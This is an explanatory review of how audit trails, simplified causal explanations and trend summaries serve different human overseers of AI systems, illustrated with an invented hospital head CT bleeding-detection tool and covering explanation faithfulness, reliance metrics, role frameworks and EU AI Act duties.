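# Explaining AI systems to different human overseers: audit trails, simplified causal explanations and trend summaries, and the evidence on what helps

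## Who oversees an AI system, what they can be shown, and how reliance is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people, called overseers, to watch an AI system and step in when it errs or creates a risk. Oversight matters most where a wrong output can injure someone or lose them a job, as in medicine, air traffic control or hiring. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk.

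Overseers seldom inspect an AI system directly, because a modern model produces each output through millions of numerical operations that nobody can read as reasons. They work instead from records, explanations and summaries of what the system does. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of inputs, outputs, system versions, actions and human decisions, from which someone can later reconstruct a case. A simplified causal explanation briefly describes the few factors that supposedly produced one output, or what would have changed it. A trend summary shows aggregate figures over time, such as error rates or differences between groups of patients.

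Developers offer explanations in the hope that people will follow the system when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. But an explanation may simply make people follow the system more, even when it is wrong. Experiments have found both effects, so it matters a good deal who reads the explanation and how researchers measure success.

### Three layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed account of who oversees AI systems. Its framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. The paper defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce, to a sufficient degree, the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to name the overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. The overseers monitor the system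 and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. The test of their work is whether harms become rarer or milder, so a hospital cannot meet it just by showing that somebody was watching.

The least an overseer can be expected to do is take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. A more demanding aim is to catch individual errors. The most demanding aim is for the person and the system together to do better than either would alone, which requires the person to intervene on bad outputs and leave good ones unchanged.

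Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight often needs at least three layers. Real-time oversight means checking single outputs as they appear, so that someone can stop or correct one before it does harm. Systemic oversight means watching aggregate behaviour in order to fix the system, or the way people use it. Compliance oversight means checking that the organisation meets its legal and contractual duties. They fill in all three for a radiology department that uses AI to help read computed tomography (CT) scans of the head, which are X-ray images of the brain in slices:

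| Layer | People | What they watch | When | What they can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | Reporting radiologists | Single outputs, set against the image and the patient's history | Continuously, during clinical work | Ignore or override an output, look again, seek a second opinion, escalate |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, clinical safety and quality teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, shifts after software updates | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents | Recalibrate or retrain the model, change the interface or protocol, suspend use |
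| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, adverse-event notices, signs of use outside the approved purpose | At periodic audits, and after serious incidents | Order retraining, restrict deployment, withdraw certification |

One person may hold two of these roles. A radiologist who reads a scan with the tool's help is its user, and she acts as a real-time overseer when she rejects a false flag. If she then reports a series of false flags to the safety team, she also contributes to the systemic layer. The compliance layer has the least clear boundary. In Gaube and colleagues' general definition, compliance officers monitor the task in real time, but in the head CT case they mostly review past events through audits and incident reports.

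On this account, monitoring works only if the right information reaches the overseer, who notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the overseer also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible action has to exist at that moment. Audit trails, explanations and trend summaries mainly help with monitoring. A safety officer who sees the error rate climb but cannot suspend the tool is hardly better able to prevent harm than one who doesn't see it.

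### One scan in three forms

Suppose a hospital uses a tool that scores every head CT scan for signs of bleeding and flags any scan that scores above 0.60. The setting follows Gaube and colleagues, but the patient, staff and figures are invented. A 71-year-old man arrives at two in the morning after a fall, and the tool flags his scan. The radiologist on duty looks at it, decides the bright spot is an old calcium deposit (calcium and fresh blood both look bright on CT) and rejects the flag.

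Some weeks later a compliance officer opens the audit trail for the case:

| Time | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| 02:14:07 | Scan 48213 arrives from scanner B |
| 02:14:52 | Tool, version 3.2, gives a bleeding score of 0.87 and flags the scan |
| 02:15:01 | Scan moves to the top of the worklist |
| 02:21:30 | Radiologist opens the scan and the tool's explanation |
| 02:26:10 | Radiologist rejects the flag; reason: "calcification" |
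| 02:29:44 | Radiologist signs the report: no acute bleeding |

The audit trail is useful to the officer, who needs to check whether the people and the system followed the rules. It records that a qualified person reviewed the flag within minutes, gave a reason and signed the report. It also includes the version number, which the officer can compare with the one the regulator approved. The trail does not explain why the score was 0.87. Nor does it show whether the radiologist was right, since a careful record of a wrong decision would look the same.

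What the radiologist had in front of her at 02:21 was much shorter:

> The scan scored 0.87 for suspected bleeding, mainly because of a bright spot, 9 mm across, deep in the left side of the brain. Without that spot, the score would have been 0.22 and the tool would not have flagged the scan.

She wanted to know what in this image had triggered the flag. The explanation let her go straight to the spot and judge it for herself. But it did not show whether the spot was blood or calcium, which she had to decide, or how often the tool is wrong about spots like this one.

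At the start of the next month a clinical safety officer receives a trend summary:

| | Last month | This month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head CT scans | 1,195 | 1,240 |
| Flags | 180 | 186 |
| Flags that radiologists rejected | 22 (12%) | 41 (22%) |
| Rejections on scanner A | 12 of 101 (12%) | 14 of 104 (13%) |
| Rejections on scanner B | 10 of 79 (13%) | 27 of 82 (33%) |

The man's scan is one of 27 in the table. The safety officer wants to know whether the tool's performance is changing and for which scans, and the table shows a jump for scanner B. Neither the record of a single case nor the explanation of a single flag could have shown that. The table doesn't show the cause, which could be new scanner settings, a software update, or one sceptical radiologist who reads most of scanner B's images. It also leaves out every bleed that the tool failed to flag. To count those, someone has to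 compare the unflagged scans with the final diagnoses.

In practice, the same form of explanation can serve more than one kind of reader. Gaube and colleagues list audit logs and case-replay tools for the systemic layer as well. A safety officer who wants to understand the rise on scanner B, for example, will have to open those 27 cases and read them.

### Kinds of explanation

The radiologist's short text combines two techniques. Naming the bright spot as the main factor is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For images, the scores are usually shown as a heatmap, also called a saliency map, with warm colours over the pixels that counted most. Some methods compute the scores from the model's internals. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) explains that others, such as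 the widely used LIME and SHAP, fit a simpler model to the complex model's inputs and outputs and take the scores from that. *Evaluation of techniques to improve a deep learning algorithm* describes a bleeding detector for head CT scans that produces such heatmaps, and reports that when the model was wrong, the heatmap could help identify the pixels it had misread.

The sentence about the score without the spot is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change in the input would have changed the output. It is appealing because an engineer can check it by altering the image and running the tool again.

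Example-based explanations present other cases instead of factors. The tool might display a typical bleed, or the three earlier scans most like the present one, with their confirmed diagnoses. Casolin and colleagues also class counterfactuals as example-based, because a counterfactual can be a nearly identical scan that the tool did not flag. For the man with the calcium deposit, examples might have been the most useful explanation. If two of the three similar scans had shown calcium, the radiologist would have learned something that the heatmap does not contain.

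All three techniques usually simplify. Casolin and colleagues point out that approximating a complex model after the fact loses information, and that people find the result easier to understand partly because they prefer explanations with few causes. That preference can also make the explanations misleading.

### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

An explanation can convince its reader and still be wrong about the system. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst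 case here, because nothing in it would make the judge doubt it.

The same thing could happen with the head CT tool. Its heatmap might highlight the bright spot when the score came from an artefact (a flaw the scanner adds to the image) near the edge of the picture. According to *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis*, a review of the field, heatmaps may highlight large anatomical structures even when the classifier uses scanner artefacts elsewhere. If scanner B had such a fault, a plausible heatmap would hide the problem from the radiologist, even though it was beginning to show in the trend summary.

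Asking radiologists whether heatmaps look right does not show whether the heatmaps reflect how the model made its predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge this faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Agreement with experts therefore measures plausibility. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* reviews a study of bleeding on head CT in which the heatmaps overlapped 78% of the bleeding points that neuroradiologists had marked. This overlap is encouraging, but it cannot show that the highlighted areas drove the predictions.

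Better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is faithful either, as an example from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. In it, a text classifier's explanations highlight random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will do better with these explanations because highlighted punctuation coincides with errors, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. A real-time overseer might accept such a system, but an engineer could not use the highlights to repair the classifier. How much faithfulness matters therefore depends partly on the job, and it matters most to people who have to fix the system or account for it.

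Researchers have several ways to test for it:

- **Erasure.** Blank out the parts that the heatmap marks as important and run the model again. In the invented case the score fell from 0.87 to 0.22 without the bright spot, as it should. Had it stayed at 0.80, the heatmap would have been wrong however sensible it looked. The method has a weakness, which *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, describes: replacing image regions with a fixed value can confound the result. An image with a grey patch is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may move for that reason alone.
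- **Randomisation.** Replace the model's learned parameters with random numbers. The heatmap should change substantially, and if it does not, then in the words of *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) it "is not explaining the model". A method can pass this check and still be uninformative.
- **Prediction.** Let an observer guess how the model will behave on a slightly different input, with and without the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should make the guesses better.

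*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) put medical heatmaps through three checks, and the results varied by model. All the vision-language models it tested (which handle images and text together) failed at least one check, while the specialised chest X-ray classifiers used as controls passed all three. Two of the checks measure how much the heatmap overlaps with marked areas of the image. The third covers up small patches and reruns the model, and by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard it is the only one that bears directly on faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful everywhere, and would prefer researchers to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

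Written explanations bring a further problem when a language model composes them. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that language models have no access to the internal processes behind their own answers, so their accounts of themselves are unlikely to be real introspection. Yet these accounts are fluent, and readers often find them persuasive even when the answer is wrong. Technical wording may persuade a layperson where a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning. Having the language model only put a faithful heatmap into words does not fully solve the problem, because it may omit or invent causes. The radiologist's three-sentence explanation would carry that risk if a language model had written it.

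### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. These are hard to measure from final decisions alone, because people can agree with the AI without relying on it. A radiologist who agrees with a tool that correctly flags a bleed may have relied on the tool, or she may have seen the bleed herself.

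To separate the two, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have each person decide twice, once alone and once after seeing the advice. The first judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues drop the four in which the first judgement and the advice agree, because there nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. From the rest they compute relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

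$$\mathrm{RAIR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{CAIR}_i}{\sum_i \mathrm{CA}_i} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{RSR} = \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{CSR}_i}{\sum_i \mathrm{IA}_i}$$

For each case *i*, CA is 1 if the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. In such a case, CAIR is 1 if the person then switched to the right answer. IA is 1 if the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. In such a case, CSR is 1 if the person kept the right answer. Otherwise each term is 0. RAIR is therefore the share of initial errors the person corrected when the advice was right, and RSR is the share of correct initial answers the person kept when the advice was wrong. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

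Suppose that radiologists in the invented hospital read a set of scans in this two-step way. In 20 cases they are first wrong and the tool is right. In 10 they are first right and the tool is wrong. The hospital then adds an explanation to the advice, and for simplicity the same mix of cases comes up again:

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switches to right advice, out of 20 | 12 | 15 |
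| RAIR | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Right first judgements kept, out of 10 | 4 | 3 |
| RSR | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Correct final decisions, out of 30 | 16 | 18 |
| Times the radiologists followed wrong advice | 6 | 7 |

With the explanation, the radiologists make two more correct decisions, which would count as a success in a study that reported only accuracy. But they have become worse at resisting the tool's mistakes. They follow its advice more often both when it is right and when it is wrong, 22 times in total instead of 18, and their accuracy improves because the tool was right in most of the disputed cases.

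That advantage depends on how often the tool is right in disputed cases. If it is right in *n* of them and wrong in *m*, the explanation adds 0.15*n* correct decisions and loses 0.10*m*. If the tool deteriorated and was right in 20 disputed cases and wrong in 40, the same explanation would add three correct decisions and lose four. The total also counts all errors equally, although a missed bleed is usually far worse than a false alarm. RAIR and RSR do not determine how to weigh these errors, but they show the loss separately from the gain.

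A similar pattern appeared with real participants. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which written explanations raised the overall appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. However, people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only when a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. Many other researchers use it, as here, to mean following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case.

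The two-step method is hard to use in practice because ordinary work seldom produces a first judgement. In the audit trail above, the flag moved the scan up the worklist before anyone had looked at it, so nobody can compute RAIR or RSR from that record. The 22% rejection rate in the trend summary can't replace these measures because it combines flags that radiologists were right to reject with flags they should have accepted. To measure RAIR and RSR, a hospital would have to ask its radiologists to commit to a reading before the flag appears, at least for a sample of scans.

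### Trust and reliance

Many studies also ask people how much they trust the AI, usually with a questionnaire. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals in an uncertain situation, while reliance is behaviour that an observer can see and count. The two do not always match. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option. Similarly, a radiologist who thinks poorly of the bleeding tool may accept its flag at the end of a night shift because ignoring a real bleed would be so dangerous.

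Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance with behavioural data. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 reported overreliance, ten used relative AI reliance (RAIR) and nine used relative self-reliance (RSR). Eight measured how often people agreed with the AI, which does not distinguish following good advice from following bad advice. Many of the studies also collected ratings of trust or confidence, but Raees and Papangelis conclude that these ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on the AI appropriately.

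They also found that the behavioural measures do not all mean the same thing. If a person is wrong at first, receives wrong advice and stays wrong, this counts as overreliance under the older approach, which ten of the studies follow. Under Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which another ten follow, it does not count at all, since the advice changed nothing. Overreliance rates from two experiments may therefore not be comparable, even when the tasks look alike. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so most of these results come from people who do not oversee AI systems for a living.

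*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral-style study of how people use AI advice, found that participants' self-reported reliance on the system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425). The questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed them.

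## Theories that match explanations to roles

### Expert systems and the first studies of auditors

The idea that different readers need different explanations predates modern machine learning. In the 1970s and 1980s researchers built expert systems, programs that gave advice by applying hand-written if-then rules. One of them, Mycin, advised doctors on infections and could print the rules it had applied to a case. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) recounts that this trace left out the reasons behind the rules. Mycin's designers did not see this as a fault at first, because they expected doctors simply to follow advice that experts had tested. It became a problem when people tried to extend the rules or teach with them. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) reports that specialists also struggled to read such traces,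 because the programs did not reason in a way they recognised.

Researchers responded by separating the trace from two other things a program could display. If an expert system had flagged the 71-year-old man's head CT scan in the invented hospital, the three might have looked like this:

- **Trace** (the steps the program took): the spot is brighter than brain tissue; the patient has fallen; a bright spot after a fall suggests bleeding.
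- **Justification** (why a step is sound): clotted blood absorbs more X-rays than brain tissue does, so it looks bright.
- **Strategy** (the plan behind the steps): look for bleeding before anything else, because it is the most urgent finding.

The justification would probably help the radiologist most with this scan because it shows the weak step in the argument, while the trace only repeats that step. The step is weak because calcium also absorbs more X-rays than brain tissue.

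In 1995 Ye and Johnson tested three kinds of explanation (traces, justifications and strategies) on professional auditors and accountants with more than six years' experience. According to Mueller and colleagues, the experimenters wrote the output of a simulated expert system's analysis of the accounts of a fictional medical products company. Participants rated how strongly they believed each of six conclusions, chose one kind of explanation to read, and rated their belief again. Their belief rose, and they preferred traces and justifications to strategies and spent longer on them. But explanations that made people believe every conclusion more, right or wrong, would have produced the same rise.

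Swinney had the danger of overreliance in mind in another 1995 study, with 41 professional auditors. The worry was that a favourable verdict from an expert system would make auditors less sceptical and the audit less effective. The system judged whether a lender had set aside enough money against bad loans. The auditors never used it themselves and worked from printouts of its conclusions and explanations. Swinney compared how far the system's explanations and those the auditors wrote themselves swayed the auditors towards agreeing with the system.

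A neural network has no rules to list, so its overseers cannot get the rule traces that older systems provided. An audit trail cannot replace those traces because it records events, not the model's reasoning. A US Army training simulation from 2004, whose developers coined the term "explainable AI", is an early example of this limitation. Mueller and colleagues report that its explanations were essentially log records of each platoon's mission, status and ammunition. The developers acknowledged that it could not explain why a platoon should approach a task in a particular way.

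### Six roles around one system

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that nobody can call a system interpretable without saying for whom. They distinguish explainability, how well a system can clarify the causes of its outputs, from transparency, how much information it provides about its internal workings and training data. They then define six roles and decide which of the two each role needs. Applied to the head CT tool, the scheme looks roughly like this:

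| Role | In the head CT case | Need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creators | The company that built the tool | Both |
| Operators | The radiologist who runs it | Explainability; transparency if it helps them put good questions to the system |
| Executors, who make the decision | The radiologist, the treating doctor, perhaps the patient | Explainability |
| Decision-subjects | The patient | Explainability, sometimes transparency |
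| Data-subjects | Patients whose scans trained the tool | Transparency |
| Examiners | The compliance officer, the regulator | Both |

The roles overlap, and Tomsett and colleagues could not fully agree on who counts as the executor in medicine. A doctor chooses the treatment options and is responsible for them, but the patient makes the final decision.

Their most practical point is that examiners, who look at past outputs, need each explanation exactly as it stood when the decision was made. The system must therefore either store the explanation or be able to regenerate an identical one. The invented hospital's audit trail records that the radiologist opened the tool's explanation at 02:21:30 but not what it said, so the compliance officer cannot tell whether it misled the radiologist. To regenerate the explanation, the hospital would have to keep version 3.2 working. Tomsett and colleagues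 warn that reproducing past behaviour might be very costly for a model that keeps learning from new data.

The scheme fits the systemic layer of oversight less well. The clinical safety officer who reads the monthly figures didn't build the tool and doesn't make decisions about patients. She is closest to an examiner, but Tomsett and colleagues use that term for people who test a system before release or investigate it afterwards, whereas she monitors it continuously while it is in use.

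### One stored explanation, opened at different layers

Writing a separate explanation for each role would be laborious. Preece and colleagues propose instead that the system store a single explanation object for each output, which software then unpacks according to who is asking. The object has three layers, each linked to the one before. For the man's scan they might contain the following:

1. **Traceability** ties the explanation to the internal state of the model, to show that the system "did the thing right". Here it would be a heatmap computed from version 3.2 itself. Developers and theorists are the main readers.
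2. **Justification** relates the input to the output in terms a user understands, to show that the system "did the right thing". It might label the highlighted area as a bright spot, 9 mm across, with the density of fresh blood. This layer is for developers and users.
3. **Assurance** refers to policy and to behaviour beyond the single case, to show that the system "does the right thing". It might give the tool's results on 200 test scans with known calcium deposits, next to the hospital's limit for false flags. Users want this layer, and so do people concerned with fairness, accountability and law.

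The radiologist would start with the object's justification, an engineer with the heatmap and the compliance officer with the test results. Any of them could follow the links to the other layers. In Preece and colleagues' own example, a wildlife-monitoring system labels an image "gorilla", and the assurance layer holds examples showing that the system does not mistake people for gorillas.

*Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) describes a harder case, in which marketplace cameras record what looks like violence, but sound recordings contain rhythmic chanting, and the event turns out to be a local dance. Traceability would mark the movements and sounds that mattered, justification would give the inferred meaning, and assurance would show that the system had considered both the harmless and the aggressive reading.

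The links between layers are useful because they stop the justification from being invented afterwards. They also pass errors upwards, so a label built on an unfaithful heatmap is unfaithful too. The object contains no human decisions, so it cannot replace the audit trail, and a safety officer would have to combine thousands of objects to see a trend.

### Goals instead of job titles

A more recent scheme, by Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, has four groups and goes further in matching them to particular techniques. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.)

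| Group | Goal | Suggested methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | Debug and improve the model | Feature attribution, simpler stand-in models such as LIME and SHAP, methods that trace the model's internal parts |
| Operators, such as doctors | Use outputs to support decisions | Counterfactual explanations |
| Validators, such as auditors | Assess fairness, robustness and compliance | Feature attribution, stand-in models, counterfactual explanations, probes of what the model has encoded |
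| Subjects, such as patients | Understand or contest a decision | Counterfactual explanations |

Dhar and colleagues warn against treating the groups as job titles. People with different titles may want the same thing, and one person may change groups, as a developer does when she audits a model. The radiologist in the invented hospital becomes something like a validator when she reports a run of false flags. A counterfactual explanation of one more scan is then of little use to her, and she needs to see the other cases. People in the same job also differ, and Dhar and colleagues contrast a senior cardiologist with an overburdened junior doctor who has less time to read.

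*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) makes the related objection that role schemes in general confuse what people know with what they need. Designers tend to reserve detailed, case-level tools for machine learning experts, although an auditor without that expertise might want the same detail. The paper also criticises these schemes for treating roles as fairly static.

It is unclear how far readers can rely on the method table. Dhar and colleagues call its matches "indicative starting points", and they depart from them in their own worked example. They use SHAP, which the table assigns to developers and validators, to explain a patient's predicted risk of readmission to a hospital clinician. They choose it because a ranked bar chart can make SHAP values readable for a clinician. That is sensible, but it implies that the right presentation can make a method suit a group the table doesn't match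 it to. The table also leaves out audit trails and trend summaries. Statistical summaries are the closest format Dhar and colleagues mention, and a separate table matches those to developers, not to the people who watch a system in use.

Hind, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *TED*, also want an explanation to match both the complexity its reader can handle and the vocabulary of the reader's field. They ask experts to write an explanation for every training example, then train the model to predict the explanation along with the decision. A loan officer would then read "insufficient salary" instead of a list of weights. The wording will suit the reader because people like the reader wrote it. But the model has learned what an expert would say about such a case, which may not be how it reached its output, so the method aims at plausibility and does little for faithfulness. Hind and colleagues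 tested it on two synthetic datasets, one of noughts-and-crosses positions and one of loans, by measuring how often the model predicted the right explanation. This test does not show whether the explanations helped readers make better decisions.

### Separate views of the same evidence

When each group has its own explanation, the explanations can contradict each other. Suppose the maker of the head CT tool releases version 3.3, which confuses calcium with blood less often. The radiologists' help page still has a warning about calcium, the compliance file contains the new test results, and the safety officer's table mixes flags from both versions. Although each account was correct when it was written, together they would leave the hospital unsure how much to trust a flag.

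Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, describe a design pattern they call shared evidence with audience-specific views. Every view, whether for engineers, managers or the public, links to the same versioned store of claims, test results and experience in use. A view may simplify, but it must mark where it does so and direct readers to the underlying material or to someone who knows it. When a claim changes, someone reviews each view that depends on it. In one of their scenarios, a public summary omits an uncertainty that the technical account includes, and a named owner must correct or withdraw the summary. Naming an owner matters because updating the shared store does not by itself inform anyone.

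The obvious drawback is upkeep. With three views and frequent software updates, a hospital would be checking explanations all year, and Zhu and colleagues accept that one view may be enough where readers' needs are similar. Privacy is a harder problem. A radiologist may look at three similar scans from other patients, but an outside auditor may have no right to see them and so could not check the evidence the view refers to. Zhu and colleagues ask that the view at least disclose this limit. Tomsett and colleagues had already suggested giving each role its own access rights, for instance by withholding explanations that would reveal another person's data.

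The shared account could also become the only authorised one. If the maker's test set contains too few calcium deposits, every view will be consistent but wrong. Zhu and colleagues therefore say that adversarial scrutiny may need independent accounts, which seems especially important for compliance oversight. They examine the pattern through hypothetical cases that they wrote and judged themselves, and say that this does not establish its effectiveness.

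### When a format should help

None of these schemes explains why a given format would improve a given person's work. Cognitive fit theory, which Vessey proposed in 1991, is one possible explanation, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) applies it to AI explanations. According to the theory, a person solves a problem by forming a mental picture of it from the task and the information on display. This is easy when the display suits the task; otherwise the person has to convert the information first, which takes effort and makes mistakes more likely. For example, to work out the rise in rejected flags on scanner B from 1,240 separate log entries, a safety officer would have to build the monthly table in her head.

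*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues for a stricter condition, that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the AI's answer. In the paper's main example, an AI says that a maze has a path to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can only trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations in the research literature instead describe how the model weighed its inputs, so the reader still has to do the task to check the answer.

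A rough calculation shows when checking pays. Let *D* be the time the task takes without help, *V* the time it takes to check the advice with the explanation, and *p* the share of advice that is wrong. If checking always exposes wrong advice, and the person then does the task from scratch, the average time per case is *V* + *pD*. This is less than *D* when

$$V < (1-p)\,D$$

When a task takes five minutes and the advice is wrong one time in five, checking the advice saves time only if it takes under four minutes. Real checks miss some errors, so the practical limit is lower.

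A path drawn through a maze can prove that a way out exists, but a faulty path does not prove that there is none. Similarly, if a tool reports bleeding and highlights a bright spot on the scan, the radiologist can examine that spot directly. If the tool reports no bleeding, she has to search the whole scan, because no highlighted spot can confirm that. Fok and Weld list medical applications among the tasks where explanations generally do not allow verification. The highlighted spot seems to be a partial exception, since it shows her where to look but not what the spot is, which fits their view that verifiability is a matter of degree.

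### What the two theories predict for each layer

Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions about single cases and explicitly exclude auditing and debugging. Applying it to the other two layers is therefore an extrapolation, though a fairly natural one, because safety and compliance officers also have claims to check.

| Layer | Task | Cognitive fit predicts | Verifiability predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
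| Real-time | Judge one scan now | A short explanation tied to the image helps | It helps only if it points to something the radiologist can check faster than she can read the scan unaided |
| Systemic | Notice a change across many scans | A trend summary helps | It helps if the officer can compare the figures with confirmed diagnoses |
| Compliance | Compare a sequence of events with the rules | An audit trail helps | It helps if the record is complete and nobody could have altered it |

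Both theories favour the same format in each row, and both predict little benefit from giving a radiologist on a night shift the full audit trail. The compliance case is the clearest. Suppose a hospital rule requires radiologists to accept or reject every flag within 15 minutes. If the trail shows a flag at 02:14:52 and a rejection at 02:26:10, the compliance officer can subtract the times to confirm that the radiologist followed the rule. Without the trail, the officer would have to interview the night staff.

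The theories make different predictions when a display suits the task but doesn't help the reader verify anything. A heatmap overlays the image the radiologist is already reading, so cognitive fit theory would predict that it helps. But if it colours half the brain, she cannot verify anything with it, and Fok and Weld would expect no benefit and perhaps more overreliance. The table of rejected flags makes the jump on scanner B easy to see, but it also doesn't let the officer check whether the rejections were right.

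Trend figures may also be more useful to the radiologist than either theory suggests. She can't use a monthly error rate to verify a single scan, but in most of the experiments Fok and Weld reviewed, explanations did no better than displaying the AI's accuracy or confidence. So telling her how often the tool is wrong about small bright spots might help her as much as the heatmap does, with far less effort.

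### Which matches rest on measured effects

Most matches between roles and formats are based on argument. Tomsett and colleagues derived their roles from the literature and from discussing scenarios among themselves, and Preece and colleagues reasoned from what each community wants. Other work draws on what people report. In a 1981 survey summarised by Mueller and colleagues, Teach and Shortliffe found that doctors strongly wanted medical advice systems to explain their advice and to adapt the explanation to the reader. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, derived three roles from practitioners' accounts of their work: those who build models, those who try to break them and those who use them. Such reports are good evidence of what people will accept and read but, as Ye and Johnson's auditors illustrate, weaker evidence of what helps people decide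 well, since people may prefer an explanation simply because it is persuasive.

The verifiability argument has more evidence behind it. Fok and Weld tabulate 29 tasks from published experiments. In all five tasks where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did just as well with only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were public. The five successes also involved a maze, trivia and other questions whose answers a person can look up or work out, while many of the failures involved predicting a person's income or whether a defendant would reoffend. People may have done better on the five because the tasks themselves were checkable.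 This partly fits Fok and Weld's own view that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

The evidence for cognitive fit is thinner. Haag pooled 27 articles and found that adding explanations to AI advice improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations on average. The type of explanation (feature attribution, counterfactual or example) made no significant difference. That counts against any table that names one technique as the best for a given group. The result is consistent with cognitive fit theory, which holds that a format helps on some tasks and hinders on others, because those effects could cancel out in an average. But it is also consistent with the type of explanation hardly mattering. Haag notes that many of the experiments compared explanation types without considering whether they suited the task.

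All the experiments in Haag's analysis also involved classification, with people choosing between set options in single cases. They are therefore relevant to the radiologist's work but hardly to the safety officer's or the compliance officer's. To test the matches for all three, researchers would have to give each format to each kind of overseer, let them do their own jobs with it, and see whether the best format changes with the job. They would also have to decide in advance which format fits which job, because otherwise they could explain any result afterwards as a good or bad fit.

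## What laws and supervisors require each role to be given

Legislators have specified what information each role must receive without waiting for experiments of that kind. The EU's AI Act does this in the most detail. It places duties on providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, and on deployers, who use one in their work. In the running example, the tool's maker is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The Act sets out what information each must supply, but only experiments and data from workplaces can show whether that information helps a radiologist make better decisions.

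| Articles | Who must act | Who uses the result | Nearest format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 19, 26(6): logs | Provider and deployer | Provider, deployer, authorities | Audit trail |
| 13: instructions for use | Provider | Deployer | Accuracy figures and known limits, with help in reading outputs |
| 14: human oversight | Provider, through the design | Overseer | Explanation, among other aids |
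| 26(5), 72: monitoring | Deployer and provider | Provider, deployer, authorities | Trend summary |
| 86: individual decisions | Deployer | Affected person | Explanation |

### When the duties apply

Most of these duties are not yet in force in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, the duties now start on 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) describes most of the requirements as delayed to December 2027, but the head CT tool would probably fall under the August 2028 date.

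Even then, if the maker first sold the hospital's model before August 2028, the Act will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. It is unclear whether a retrained version 3.3 would count as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and this deadline may apply to public hospitals.

The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit the duties in Articles 12, 13, 14 and 19 where medical device law already gives equal protection. The rules on logging, instructions and oversight design could therefore become lighter for the CT tool. This power does not extend to the hospital's duties under Article 26 or the maker's monitoring under Article 72.

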